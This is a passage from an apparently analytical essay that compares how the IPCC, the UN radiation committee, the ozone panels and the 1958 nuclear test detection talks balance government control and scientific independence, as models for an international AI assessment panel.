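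Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said the two leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but "didn't get into definitions", according to a Reuters report carried in Romanian by Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent's account of the trip in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* covers military AI and chip exports but does not mention a second session of the dialogue or any joint testing.

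The two governments have announced no plans for a joint technical assessment, shared experts, a common test or a jointly written text. The participants are national delegates in the strictest sense, like the rival delegations in the early nuclear test talks. Exchanging testing practices would be useful, particularly if it led both countries to measure the same things. But each government would still choose which models to test and how much of the results to share.

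## The climate panel: scientists write, governments approve

On climate change, by contrast, the United States, China and about a hundred other governments have repeatedly agreed on the wording of scientific summaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the panel. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports. Several proposals for an AI panel borrow from this arrangement.

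Each assessment has three main volumes, one from each of the panel's working groups, covering the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (ways to limit emissions). A volume usually has more than 1,000 pages and comes with a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024), a study based on observation and interviews, describes the summaries as the panel's most widely circulated products. Ministers quote them in speeches and diplomats take them into negotiations, so governments put most of their effort into the summaries.

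### Before the approval session

Governments elect a bureau of experts to oversee each assessment. In 2014 it had 31 members, according to the *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on the panel's meetings. The co-chairs of the working groups have the most influence over the text, because they manage the drafting and usually preside when governments approve the summary. Individual governments pay for the co-chairs' small support staffs. The panel's secretariat in Geneva organises meetings but does not write the findings.

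Some bureau members have also represented their countries in climate negotiations. When the panel's conflict-of-interest committee asked outside advisers about this, they said there was "an inherent conflict of interest" because governments nominate the bureau, and they recommended fuller disclosure. The committee went further, saying that the panel's elected leaders should preferably stay out of any negotiating body that uses the panel's findings. The IPCC's (2014) record of its Berlin session shows that some delegations rejected this, saying that nominations were a matter for governments and that developing countries had too few experts to keep the two jobs separate.

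Governments also approve the outline of each volume before the authors start writing. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage. The outline still leaves the authors a lot of freedom in how they treat each topic.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau selects them. For the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominations. They serve as individuals and the panel doesn't pay them. In the 2022 mitigation volume, about 80% of the authors worked at universities or research institutes and about 5% at national ministries. A few worked for oil companies. Truthout's *IPCC Report's Analysis of Fossil Fuel Industry Excluded From Policymakers' Brief* notes that a senior employee of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was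 one of a chapter's two coordinating lead authors.

The bureau tries to balance disciplines, regions and gender when choosing authors. Anthropology News adds that drawing authors from many countries also helps diplomatically, because approval tends to go more smoothly when some of them know officials in their own governments.

The authors then draft without government supervision. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final draft of the summary. Reviewers sent more than 38,000 comments on the 2014 mitigation volume. Review editors check that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025). The panel also publishes the comments, so a government's objection to a sentence is public, unlike its comments on the International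 AI Safety Report.

### Line by line

Until the pandemic moved approval sessions online, they usually lasted about five days and often ran through at least one night. A co-chair puts a paragraph on a large screen. The authors responsible for it sit on the podium and explain the evidence, and delegates ask for changes. If the delegates can't agree, those most concerned leave the hall with some of the authors to work out new wording. Delegates may send a photograph of the new wording to their capital or phone a minister. The wording then returns to the full session, where any government can object again.

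Many of the changes are harmless. In Berlin in 2014, Switzerland proposed saying that the report "assesses" the literature rather than "focuses on" it, and everyone agreed. Other requests are more substantive. While governments were approving the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to passages about cutting emissions. "Unabated" refers to emissions that nobody captures, so it leaves room for countries to keep burning fossil fuels if they capture the carbon dioxide.

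The IPCC's (2018) procedures distinguish approving a text from accepting it. Delegates approve the summary but only accept the full volume, as a whole, without going through it line by line. They also can't add a claim to the summary that the chapters don't support. The authors judge whether a proposed change is consistent with the chapters, and the co-chairs introduce the new wording.

However, the authors sometimes edit the chapters afterwards to match the approved summary, as they did after Berlin. The consistency rule also doesn't prevent omissions. A summary that leaves out an important finding still agrees with the full report, so a government that can't get a sentence changed may be able to get it deleted.

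In principle, everyone must agree. In the earlier invented example of five delegations, that rule let the most reluctant government control the warning. The climate panel's rules weaken that control a little, because governments must only do their best to reach consensus, and a dissenting view can go on record. These provisions mattered at the 1995 session in Madrid that approved the panel's well-known finding of a "discernible human influence" on climate. The Saudi delegation objected to wording that a small group had settled in its absence. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper. Mohammad Al Sabban, who led the Saudis, told him that an author's job was to serve governments and "not to have an independent opinion". No other country supported Saudi Arabia, and it withdrew its objection when it faced being the only one named in a footnote.

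Governments participate very unequally in these sessions. On average, 111 have attended the approval of each synthesis report, which combines the three volumes, and most have sent only one delegate, who cannot follow several small groups at once. Hughes found that the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions recorded when governments approved the three main summaries of the sixth assessment.

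Authorship is also uneven. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied about a third of the people who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments. Approval lets India, Saudi Arabia or a Caribbean island state challenge a text written mostly by scientists in richer countries. Their objections are sometimes valid, and if scientists published on their own authority, these countries would need another way to raise them.

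### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

The clearest case of governments deleting text for political reasons is the 2014 mitigation summary. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had binding emissions targets. By 2014, governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement and disagreed about whether fast-growing economies should take on similar duties.

The authors' draft included figures that grouped countries by income. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, described them in *At the IPCC* (2014), a London Review of Books blog post. The figures showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries had soared in the previous decade, which helped explain why global emissions were growing faster despite concern about climate change.

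The written comments had already shown that the presentation of emissions would cause trouble, with each side asking for true information that suited its position. Comments in line with developed countries' positions complained that the draft neglected the rise in developing countries' emissions. One cited an estimate that developing countries had produced 48% of all greenhouse gas emissions between 1850 and 2010. China wrote that the draft gave too much weight to the years from 2000 to 2010, and asked for long-term and per-person figures.

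A small group of delegates and authors met over three days and could not agree. The session then removed the figures and the accompanying text. Hughes reports four deleted figures, while Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, counted three figures and ten figure panels.

Delegates gave two kinds of reason, the first about method. According to Third World Resurgence, several developing countries argued that putting a country permanently in one group could distort the results if its circumstances changed, and that the panel had not usually grouped countries by income. This is a reasonable scientific objection, which the authors might have addressed with a different grouping or a clear note. The second reason, that policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations on a new climate agreement, is unrelated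 to whether the figures were accurate.

Broome blamed a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, but the IPCC's record shows that the opposition went well beyond oil exporters. It lists reservations about the income groups from thirteen delegations, including India, Bolivia, the Bahamas and the Maldives. The last two are low-lying island states with strong reasons to want action on emissions, so a wish to protect fossil fuels can't explain the whole dispute.

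The income groups stayed in the full report. Bolivia's delegate objected to them there too, but conceded that they could be "appropriate for scientific results", according to the Third World Network. Some of the report's authors published the deleted figures in the journal Science. The data therefore remained available, but governments had not endorsed them.

The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233 in the same session. Robert Stavins, the economist who had helped draft it, complained in a letter to the panel's leaders and published the letter. When some commentators took this as an attack on climate science, he explained in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that he had criticised only the effect of government approval on one section of the summary.

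### How much governments change

The Berlin session was unusual. Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In six, governments and authors added many more words than they deleted. The two exceptions came out of especially tense sessions. The 2007 summary on impacts lost 47 words for every 100 it gained, and the 2014 mitigation summary, approved in Berlin, lost 33.

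Politically sensitive passages also often grew. Text about an apparent slowdown in warming, which the press had covered heavily, more than doubled in length in the 2013 summary on physical science. In 2014, governments deleted a box on the climate convention's central goal from one summary but approved a longer version of a similar box in another after extensive discussion. Mach and colleagues think the way the co-chairs handled a session also affected the outcome.

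They also examined all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. Authors made 598 of these before the session in response to written comments. The researchers assigned each change up to two purposes from a list of 11. The table shows six of these purposes, each as a share of all purposes assigned.

| Purpose of the change | Authors' changes before the session | Changes during the session |
|---|---|---|
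| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis or balance | 12% | 17% |

This suggests that delegates in the room mostly asked for a fuller and more useful text, and that the written review had already dealt with much of the rest. But the researchers were judging their own work. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary, and the team relied on its own knowledge of the reasons for each change. Their involvement gave them information no outsider had, but also an interest in the answer. Word counts are also a limited measure, because adding "unabated" barely lengthens a sentence but can change what it implies for a country with large oil reserves.

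Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, looked for a less visible kind of influence in the 4,954 written comments that governments sent on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. The United States sent the most. Research assistants checked whether each comment had led to a change, and Crippa and Bayer then identified the authors responsible for the passage. The panel's authors acted on almost a third of the 3,646 comments analysed, and about one in twelve led to a deletion.

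A country's comments were more likely to succeed when more of the academics responsible for the passage worked in that country. As that share rose from zero to about a third, the estimated chance of success rose by 20 percentage points. Crippa and Bayer do not think that governments were giving the authors orders, since they found no such effect among authors from ministries, companies and other non-research employers. They suggest that academics hope for public appointments or for research money in their own fields. This complicates Hammarskjöld's warning about officials on loan from governments, because here the academics appeared to be the ones who favoured their own countries.

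Another possible explanation is that a country with many energy experts has more authors in the energy chapter and also sends better comments on it. The researchers adjusted for differences between countries and between passages, but that doesn't rule out this kind of specialisation. In a separate experiment, they showed 167 former authors invented comments with randomly assigned nationalities. Academics did not favour comments attributed to their own governments. However, the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and its participants decided alone, whereas real authors work in teams and can justify a decision by pointing to the full report.

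Neither study can establish what delegates or authors wanted. Someone who asks for a caveat may think the evidence is weak or may want to protect an industry, and the resulting sentence will look the same. The 11 categories used by Mach and colleagues do not include national interest, which would be hard to code for. The public record is also least detailed on the small groups, where detail matters most, because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin doesn't identify countries when it reports on them. Researchers know more about delegates' motives in Berlin because the delegates openly said they were worried about the negotiations.

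### Whether the panel is too cautious

Reluctant governments have so much power that the panel might be expected to understate the danger, and some delegates have tried to make it do so. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing or qualifying the word "very" in a draft statement that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. At another session that year, a lead author reportedly walked out after delegates lowered the certainty of a statement. In 2022, The New Republic found that the mitigation summary had hardly any direct language about phasing out coal, oil and gas, although the full report was much blunter.

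But governments are only one source of caution. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their professional norms favour restraint and they fear looking alarmist. If that is right, an assessment by scientists alone would also be too cautious, though perhaps less so.

In 2019, Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the standard terms for confidence and likelihood in the panel's 2013 volume on physical science. The average level of confidence was medium, and they judged the tone to be very conservative. Delegates had not edited the full volume line by line, which suggests that the scientists and the panel's guidance on uncertainty also contributed to the caution. But a count can't show that the scientists were too cautious, because medium confidence may have been correct for many of those findings.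 Testing that requires comparing the statements with later evidence.

The table above omits changes to how strongly the authors qualified a finding, which made up 6% of the purposes during the session and 5% before it. Delegates may have added more caveats than they removed, but they did not mainly adjust caveats, at least in that summary.

Strong findings can also survive determined opposition. In 2013, the draft summary on physical science said that warming depends roughly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. This supports the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on all future emissions, which is awkward for countries that expect to emit much more. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to the finding, according to *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2021), and it was reportedly the last part that governments approved. The scientists who wrote the draft had expected resistance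 and had made sure they could support every sentence. The approved text on total emissions was almost twice as long as the draft version.

The panel has also overstated the effects of climate change. Its 2007 report wrongly claimed that the Himalayas could lose all their glaciers within a few decades. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists this error among the events that led the panel to change its procedures. Government review did not catch the error, so it is no guarantee against exaggeration either.

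### Whether approval binds governments

The best argument for this laborious process is that governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved themselves. De Pryck and Hulme write that approval makes governments active participants and gives them ownership of the content. Mach made a similar argument in a statement from Carnegie Science, and Field called the process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News's *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* Both had worked on the panel's reports and may be partial, but the claim is plausible. A delegate who helped rewrite a sentence can't easily say that foreign scientists imposed it, and other countries can quote it in later negotiations. Delegates also argue over the text all night, which suggests they expect it to matter afterwards.

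Governments' ownership of the summaries they approve has limits, though. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. That December, at a UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. They avoided endorsing the approved sentences in a setting with political consequences, but did not claim they were false.

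Even when a government's delegation has approved a text, the country's other politicians may still not know what it says. Britain's government has been among the most active in the panel since it began. Yet *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* (2025), a study of how well people understood the panel's message, found that members of the British Parliament underestimated how soon global emissions had to peak.

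No study has compared the panel's influence with that of a similar body whose summaries governments did not approve, so the size of the benefit of approval is unknown. It probably depends on whether a government already wants to act. Approval gives a government that does a text that its opponents at home can't easily call foreign or partisan. It also makes rejecting the science diplomatically harder for governments that don't want to act, though some are willing to do so anyway.

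### The timetable, the American withdrawal and a summary that failed

Governments can also control a report by deciding when it appears. They have disagreed about the schedule of the seventh assessment since it began in 2023. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years, and the next review ends in 2028. The EU, small island states and many others wanted all three volumes in time for that review. India, Saudi Arabia and several other countries wanted more time, arguing that a rushed schedule would leave scientists in developing countries too little time to publish research and take part. Governments met in Sofia in 2024 and in Hangzhou and Lima in 2025 but did not agree on a timetable at any of these meetings.

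The concern about developing countries is legitimate, because so few authors have come from them. But a volume that appears after the review can't inform it, however strong its wording. Delaying a volume can therefore have much the same effect as deleting text from it, and outsiders find it even harder to tell which governments want a delay for that reason.

The United States has left the process. In February 2025, the Trump administration kept its delegation away from the Hangzhou meeting. NASA also ended its support for the staff of the mitigation working group, whose co-chair, Katherine Calvin, was then NASA's chief scientist. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the panel, the UN climate convention and dozens of other organisations.

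American scientists could still become authors without their government's nomination. A group of American universities nominated scientists through the route for observer organisations, and the bureau selected some of them. Like the two Americans on the UN's AI panel, they can serve without their government's support, but they can no longer count on federal money for travel or staff. Scientists who work for federal agencies will probably find it hard to take part at all.

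The panel also loses the United States, which sent more comments on the 2022 mitigation summary than any other government, many of them technical corrections. Other delegations may find it easier to agree without it, but the country with the highest emissions in history will not have approved the result.

Delegates can fail to agree on a summary at all, as they did with the seventh edition of the UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook. The report was the work of 287 scientists from 82 countries and covered climate change, biodiversity, pollution and land. Governments met in Nairobi in late October 2025 but failed to approve its summary for policymakers. The programme published the full report on 9 December without an agreed summary.

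Robert Watson, a co-chair of the report and former chair of the climate panel, told the BBC that a small number of countries had hijacked the process. He said the United States stayed away for most of the meeting, joined remotely at the end and said it could not accept most of the text. This is the account of one participant who had spent years on the report. But the outcome fits a weakness of requiring everyone to agree, since a government that wants no summary has no reason to compromise on its wording.

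The scientists' work still came out, because the chapters did not need line-by-line approval. The climate panel's full volumes have the same protection, and its governments have so far always agreed on a summary eventually. They nearly failed in the 1990s over a volume on the economics of climate change. It reported estimates that put a higher monetary value on a human life in rich countries than in poor ones. Developing countries would not accept this valuation, and governments needed an extra session to approve the summary.

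## The radiation committee: scientists chosen by states, drafts by expert groups

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) estimates how much radiation people receive from sources such as radon gas, medical scans and nuclear accidents, and how that radiation affects their health. Unlike the climate panel, it largely combines the roles of author and government delegate, because its delegates are scientists. They decide what to study, comment on the drafts and approve the finished reports.

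The UN General Assembly chooses the committee's member countries, those countries choose the scientists, and the scientists approve the reports. Short descriptions of the committee tend to understate the part that governments play. Pouget and colleagues, for example, write that the General Assembly appoints the scientists and that governments review the drafts but do not approve them.

### Who writes and who approves

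The Assembly gave seats to 15 countries in 1955 and has since raised the number to 31, according to UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024). UNSCEAR's *Update on the activities of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2020) reports that when the pandemic forced the committee to move a session, the secretariat asked member countries to confirm their earlier nominations or name new representatives, alternates and experts. A government can therefore replace its scientists between sessions, so they are formally national delegates, whatever their academic standing.

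The UN Environment Programme appoints the head of the secretariat. The staff organise the sessions, circulate drafts, run surveys of radiation exposure and help the committee's elected officers recruit outside scientists. Staff and consultants help prepare the reports, but groups of experts do most of the drafting. Each group includes a few "critical reviewers".

Some of these experts work for governments. Cameron Lawrence, a lead writer of the latest report on public exposure, is an assistant director at Australia's radiation protection agency (ARPANSA, *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report*, 2026). Australia also has a seat on the committee, so a government employee can help write a report that the same government's delegation later helps approve.

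The delegations comment on the drafts in writing and then discuss them at a yearly session in Vienna. About 180 scientists from 30 member countries and ten international organisations attended the May 2024 session (UN Information Service, 2024), where the committee approved two reports, subject to agreed changes. The committee approves the whole scientific text, whereas governments at the climate panel approve only the summary in detail.

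The General Assembly has much less to do with the text. In its yearly resolution on the subject, *Действие атомной радиации* (2025, Russian version), member states "take note" of the committee's report and reaffirm its independent role, but they do not negotiate the findings. Delegates approved the previous year's resolution without a vote, and speakers stressed the need for apolitical work, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation*.

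The process is slow. The table shows five recent evaluations, with the size of each expert group in May 2024.

| Subject | Experts | Countries they came from | Committee agreed to the work | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cancers after radiotherapy | 37 | 17 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Public exposure to radiation | 57 | 20 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Studies of radiation and cancer | 27 | 8 | 2019 | 2025 |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 20 | 12 | 2020 | 2025 |
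| The nervous system | 36 | 13 | 2020 | Expected in 2029 |

Part of the delay is due to a lack of money. By 2024, the committee had not started three evaluations that it had planned to begin since 2020, because the secretariat lacked the resources. Because the UN was short of cash, the committee received only 60% of its regular budget for non-staff costs that year, and 16 member countries paid for their own delegates to attend the session. Six countries also gave to a trust fund, which UNSCEAR called an unpredictable and unsustainable source of income. These funding arrangements don't give any government power over the wording of a report, but a shortage of staff affects which questions the committee can answer and when.

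The committee also relies on governments for data. For the report on public exposure, 61 countries, less than a third of the UN's membership, had sent in figures by December 2023. The experts could add published research and data from international organisations, but they said the evaluation was "critically dependent" on reliable national data. Independent authors would have faced the same gaps in national data.

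### Fallout and the design of 1955

The committee came out of a dispute about nuclear tests. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The following year, the United States proposed an international committee on radiation. In its memorandum to the General Assembly, it stated that, on the evidence it had, properly safeguarded tests were no threat to human health.

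Poland accused the United States and some other governments of trying to reassure the public about fallout, according to the record of one of the UN General Assembly's debates, *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955). Poland was a Soviet ally, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to embarrass Washington, but the charge fits the American memorandum, which had stated a reassuring conclusion before the committee existed.

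The Soviet delegate wanted the Assembly to take a position on ending the tests. The British delegate saw no reason to treat radiation from explosions separately from radiation from peaceful uses, since both could cause genetic mutations. The Soviet delegate answered that the two were as different as "a hurricane and a fan". Britain had a good scientific point, because the body responds to a dose in the same way whoever caused it. The point was also convenient for a country with nuclear weapons, because a report on radiation from every source would show fallout next to natural radiation and X-rays, which exposed most people to more.

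The two sides also disagreed about how to fill the seats. The first draft named 11 countries and asked each to designate "one scientist". According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955), India objected that this scientist would need help and would have to choose colleagues himself, which governments normally did for their delegations. Britain thought that several scientists from each country would make the committee unwieldy, and preferred to let the 11 members call on alternates and consultants.

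Brazil gave the clearest argument for appointing countries rather than individuals. Its delegate said that a country could put all its resources at the committee's disposal, while an individual could contribute only his own knowledge, "however outstanding". The argument was strong because scientists in this field needed measurements from around the world, and governments controlled many of them.

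India also asked the committee to collectively evaluate the national reports it received. Britain opposed this. Its delegate said that even the geneticists of a single country found it extraordinarily difficult to agree, so the committee should first gather the facts and judge how useful each report was. India's idea has lasted better, since the modern committee spends most of its time on collective evaluations.

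The United States wanted to keep the committee at 11 members. Ecuador, speaking for 20 Latin American countries, complained that the draft gave four seats to English-speaking countries and one to Latin America. It proposed adding Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico, and all four were among the committee's 15 original members.

The Soviet Union tried and failed to add the People's Republic of China, which the UN did not then recognise as China's government. The draft also restricted the committee to information from members of the UN or its specialised agencies, and India and the Soviet Union objected that a worldwide hazard needed worldwide data. The US Operations Coordinating Board's *Briefing Note re Status Report* (March 1956) warned of "the usual political maneuvering" over China at the first session, which would be closed to the public. The Assembly did not invite China to join until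 1986, so a committee of supposedly scientific delegations lacked one from the world's most populous country for three decades, for political reasons.

### The first report on low doses

The committee's 1958 report was awkward for the nuclear powers, although they had seats on the committee and could have used them to make it bland. The members concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm, and perhaps also harm to the people exposed. They did not know whether leukaemia had a threshold, a dose below which radiation would not cause it, so they made estimates both with and without one. Fallout gave very small doses to very large numbers of people, so nuclear tests might cause no leukaemia if there was a threshold, but would cause some every year if there was not.

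The committee listed an end to contamination from nuclear explosions among the steps that would benefit human health, alongside avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine and industry, but it did not call for a ban on tests. The Soviet Union could cite the benefit of ending tests, while the United States and Britain could point out that the same list included medical exposure.

This result is better than the invented example of five delegations would suggest, because the most reluctant governments did not reduce the warning to nothing. One reason may be that the delegates were scientists who had to defend their position to other scientists. Another may be that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted opposite things from the text, so neither could easily move it far toward its own position. The UN General Assembly recorded that, later that year, the sponsors of a resolution commended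 the committee for a valuable report and asked it to continue under the same mandate.

### Fukushima

The committee faced a similar wording problem after the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. In its 2013 report, it expected no discernible increase in radiation-related disease among the public or their descendants, but did not rule out a rise in thyroid cancer among the most exposed children. Critics, including doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons, accused it of playing down the harm.

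Much of the argument was about the word "discernible", because a real increase can be too small to discern. Suppose that 400,000 people in a population of one million would develop cancer anyway during their lives, and that radiation causes another 500 cases. The total would rise by about 0.1%. Chance alone could easily change it by that much, so no study of the whole population could detect the extra cases. A scientist who reported no discernible increase and a campaigner who said that 500 people had become ill would both be correct. The committee's wording describes what researchers can expect to detect, which may not be what a worried parent in Fukushima reasonably wants to know.

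The follow-up report went through the normal procedure despite the pandemic. In May 2020, the secretariat sent the draft to the delegations for comment. They could not meet in July as planned, so their representatives discussed it online. According to UNSCEAR, they found no major issues in this draft or two others and expected to approve all three in November.

The committee published the follow-up in March 2021, ten years after the accident. Using newer data, it estimated doses similar to or lower than before, and again expected no discernible effect on the public's health. By then, screening had found many thyroid cancers in children from the area. The committee thought the probable cause was the very sensitive screening, which picks up tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

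The two reports' agreement is some evidence for the finding, but weaker evidence than if separate organisations had written them. The same committee approved both, and the second began as an update of the first. Japan, the country with most at stake, had a seat throughout. Its scientists knew the data and the local conditions, and delegates from 20 or more other countries could challenge them. But readers who suspected Japan of wanting a reassuring answer had a reason to doubt the finding, which they would not have had if the authors had answered to nobody.

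### The ozone panels

The assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, give governments less control over the text. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss, and a third the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Governments nominate experts, but under the technology panel's rules they serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from whoever nominated them. Many come from companies, since engineers who make refrigerators know best whether a substitute works. The panels publish their assessments without line-by-line approval, and governments then negotiate over what to do about them. A government can reject a policy based on a finding it dislikes, but it has no delegate on the panel who can change the finding.

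### Stable science or a narrow subject?

Pouget and colleagues think the radiation committee would be a poor model for AI because it has had an easier job. They argue that radiation science is relatively stable, that the committee avoids questions of economic benefits and safety standards, and that it has only 31 member countries.

The argument about stability, as stated, is the weakest. In 1955, nobody knew how much harm small doses did, and governments set up the committee partly because the experts disagreed. Some of that uncertainty remains. A workshop organised by Conexus Nuclear (2026) met in Ottawa in November 2025 to discuss, among other things, "persistent uncertainties" about low doses. Even basic figures change. In 2024, the committee raised its estimate of the average yearly dose from natural sources by a quarter, from 2.4 to 3.0 millisieverts (the usual unit for radiation doses).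 It had better methods, and its radon data now covered over 60% of the world's population instead of less than 40%, so the higher estimate did not necessarily mean that people were receiving more radiation.

However, a better version of the argument concerns speed. Radiation science may be unsettled, but it moves slowly enough that an evaluation that takes five years is still useful when it appears. The UN panel on AI had about two months to assess the Hugging Face incident. A committee that needed several rounds of comments from 31 delegations would have had trouble doing that in time, even if all its members were scientists.

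Small membership probably matters more at the radiation committee, where delegations have to agree on the text, than at the ozone panels. It doesn't explain the panels' results, because every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol. Independent authors write the panels' reports, so the treaty can have nearly 200 parties without needing more drafters.

A narrow subject is the most convincing explanation, and the only one that fits both cases well. In 1955, Britain resisted attempts to add protection, medical treatment and "other relevant matters" to the committee's mandate. Other bodies still set the safety standards, so the hardest arguments about acceptable risk and cost take place outside the committee.

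The committee does not completely separate science from policy. Its 2024 report advised that fear of a second cancer alone should not deter cancer patients from radiotherapy. It has also found that coal power gave the public and workers a larger combined dose than nuclear power in 2010, a result that the nuclear industry can use. But these conclusions concern doses and health, so delegates can use measurements to dispute them. Delegates would have far more to disagree about in an AI assessment that covered jobs, elections and military advantage, and far fewer measurements to help them settle their disagreements.

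## Detecting nuclear tests: rival delegations and an international data centre

Even good measurements don't always settle disagreements between national scientists. In 1958 and 1959, delegations from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could reliably detect secret nuclear tests. They reached an agreement at the first meeting, when they had very little data, but couldn't agree on what the additional data meant at the second. Governments did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996. Under that treaty, an international staff analyses the measurements, and each government decides for itself what they prove.

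### The delegations and their instructions

By 1958, fear of fallout had put governments under pressure to stop testing. The United States wanted a way to detect violations before it agreed to a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists begin by studying detection. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reports that Khrushchev at first refused, arguing that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but then agreed in May.

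The Conference of Experts opened on 1 July. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western delegation. Delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sat opposite them.

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how carefully the American government balanced the three members of its delegation. Robert Bacher, a physicist, mildly favoured a test ban. Ernest Lawrence, who ran one of the two American weapons laboratories, opposed it. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the chairman, counted as neutral. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller, the best-known opponent of a ban, but dropped the idea when others resisted.

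The Western delegation had no diplomats as full members, only three fairly junior State Department advisers. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he strongly influenced the Soviet position.

John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, told the American scientists to treat their job as a "purely scientific technical matter". They were to establish what each detection method could do and outline possible monitoring systems. Nobody told them how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate. That was a military and political question, because it depended on what a cheat could gain from small tests, and the government had not answered it. One of the scientists' few political instructions was to make sure the network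 would cover mainland China, whose government Washington did not recognise, without mentioning the country. They therefore asked for a "worldwide" system.

The Soviet scientists seem to have had closer supervision. Scoville, an adviser to the Western delegation, recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviets asked for a day's delay during the opening argument about the agenda, "obviously to obtain instructions". They later held up the conclusions on aircraft for several weeks, apparently for the same reason.

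### A network of about 180 posts

Sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris can reveal most explosions in the air or the sea. If an explosion is deep enough underground to trap the debris, only seismic waves reach distant instruments, and earthquakes produce those too. In 1958 the scientists had seismic data from one such nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

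They planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at each station should first move up. An earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. Background noise can hide this first movement if the signal is weak.

The delegations settled some disputes with evidence. When the Soviet scientists gave theoretical estimates of the range for detecting sound waves, three Western scientists spent the night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests, which showed much shorter ranges. The Soviet side accepted the shorter ranges with minor changes. The Western side wanted aircraft to collect debris, a sensitive request because aircraft can be used to spy. The two sides agreed that a country could use its own planes, with foreign observers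 on board. This was the only wording the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

The main argument was about the number of monitoring posts.

| Proposal | Posts | What it could do about underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, identify 5% of 1-kiloton, 50% of 5-kiloton and 90% of 20-kiloton explosions |
| American calculation | About 650 | Identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
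| Presented by Britain and adopted | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Recognise as natural about 90% of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion |

The adopted network would also have a good chance of detecting 1-kiloton explosions in the atmosphere. Each post would need about 30 specialists, and Scoville expected 15 to 20 of the posts to be in the Soviet Union. Between 20 and 100 events a year at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion would remain unexplained, and inspectors could visit the sites. The report did not settle who would decide when to send them.

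Before accepting this network, Fisk tried to find out whether Washington considered the risk acceptable, and got no answer. He suggested that the report describe the strengths and limits of all three systems, which would have left the choice to governments. Fedorov would accept only a report that recommended one. The diplomats therefore started from the scientists' compromise, although no government had decided that a 5-kiloton limit was good enough.

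### New data and a muffled explosion

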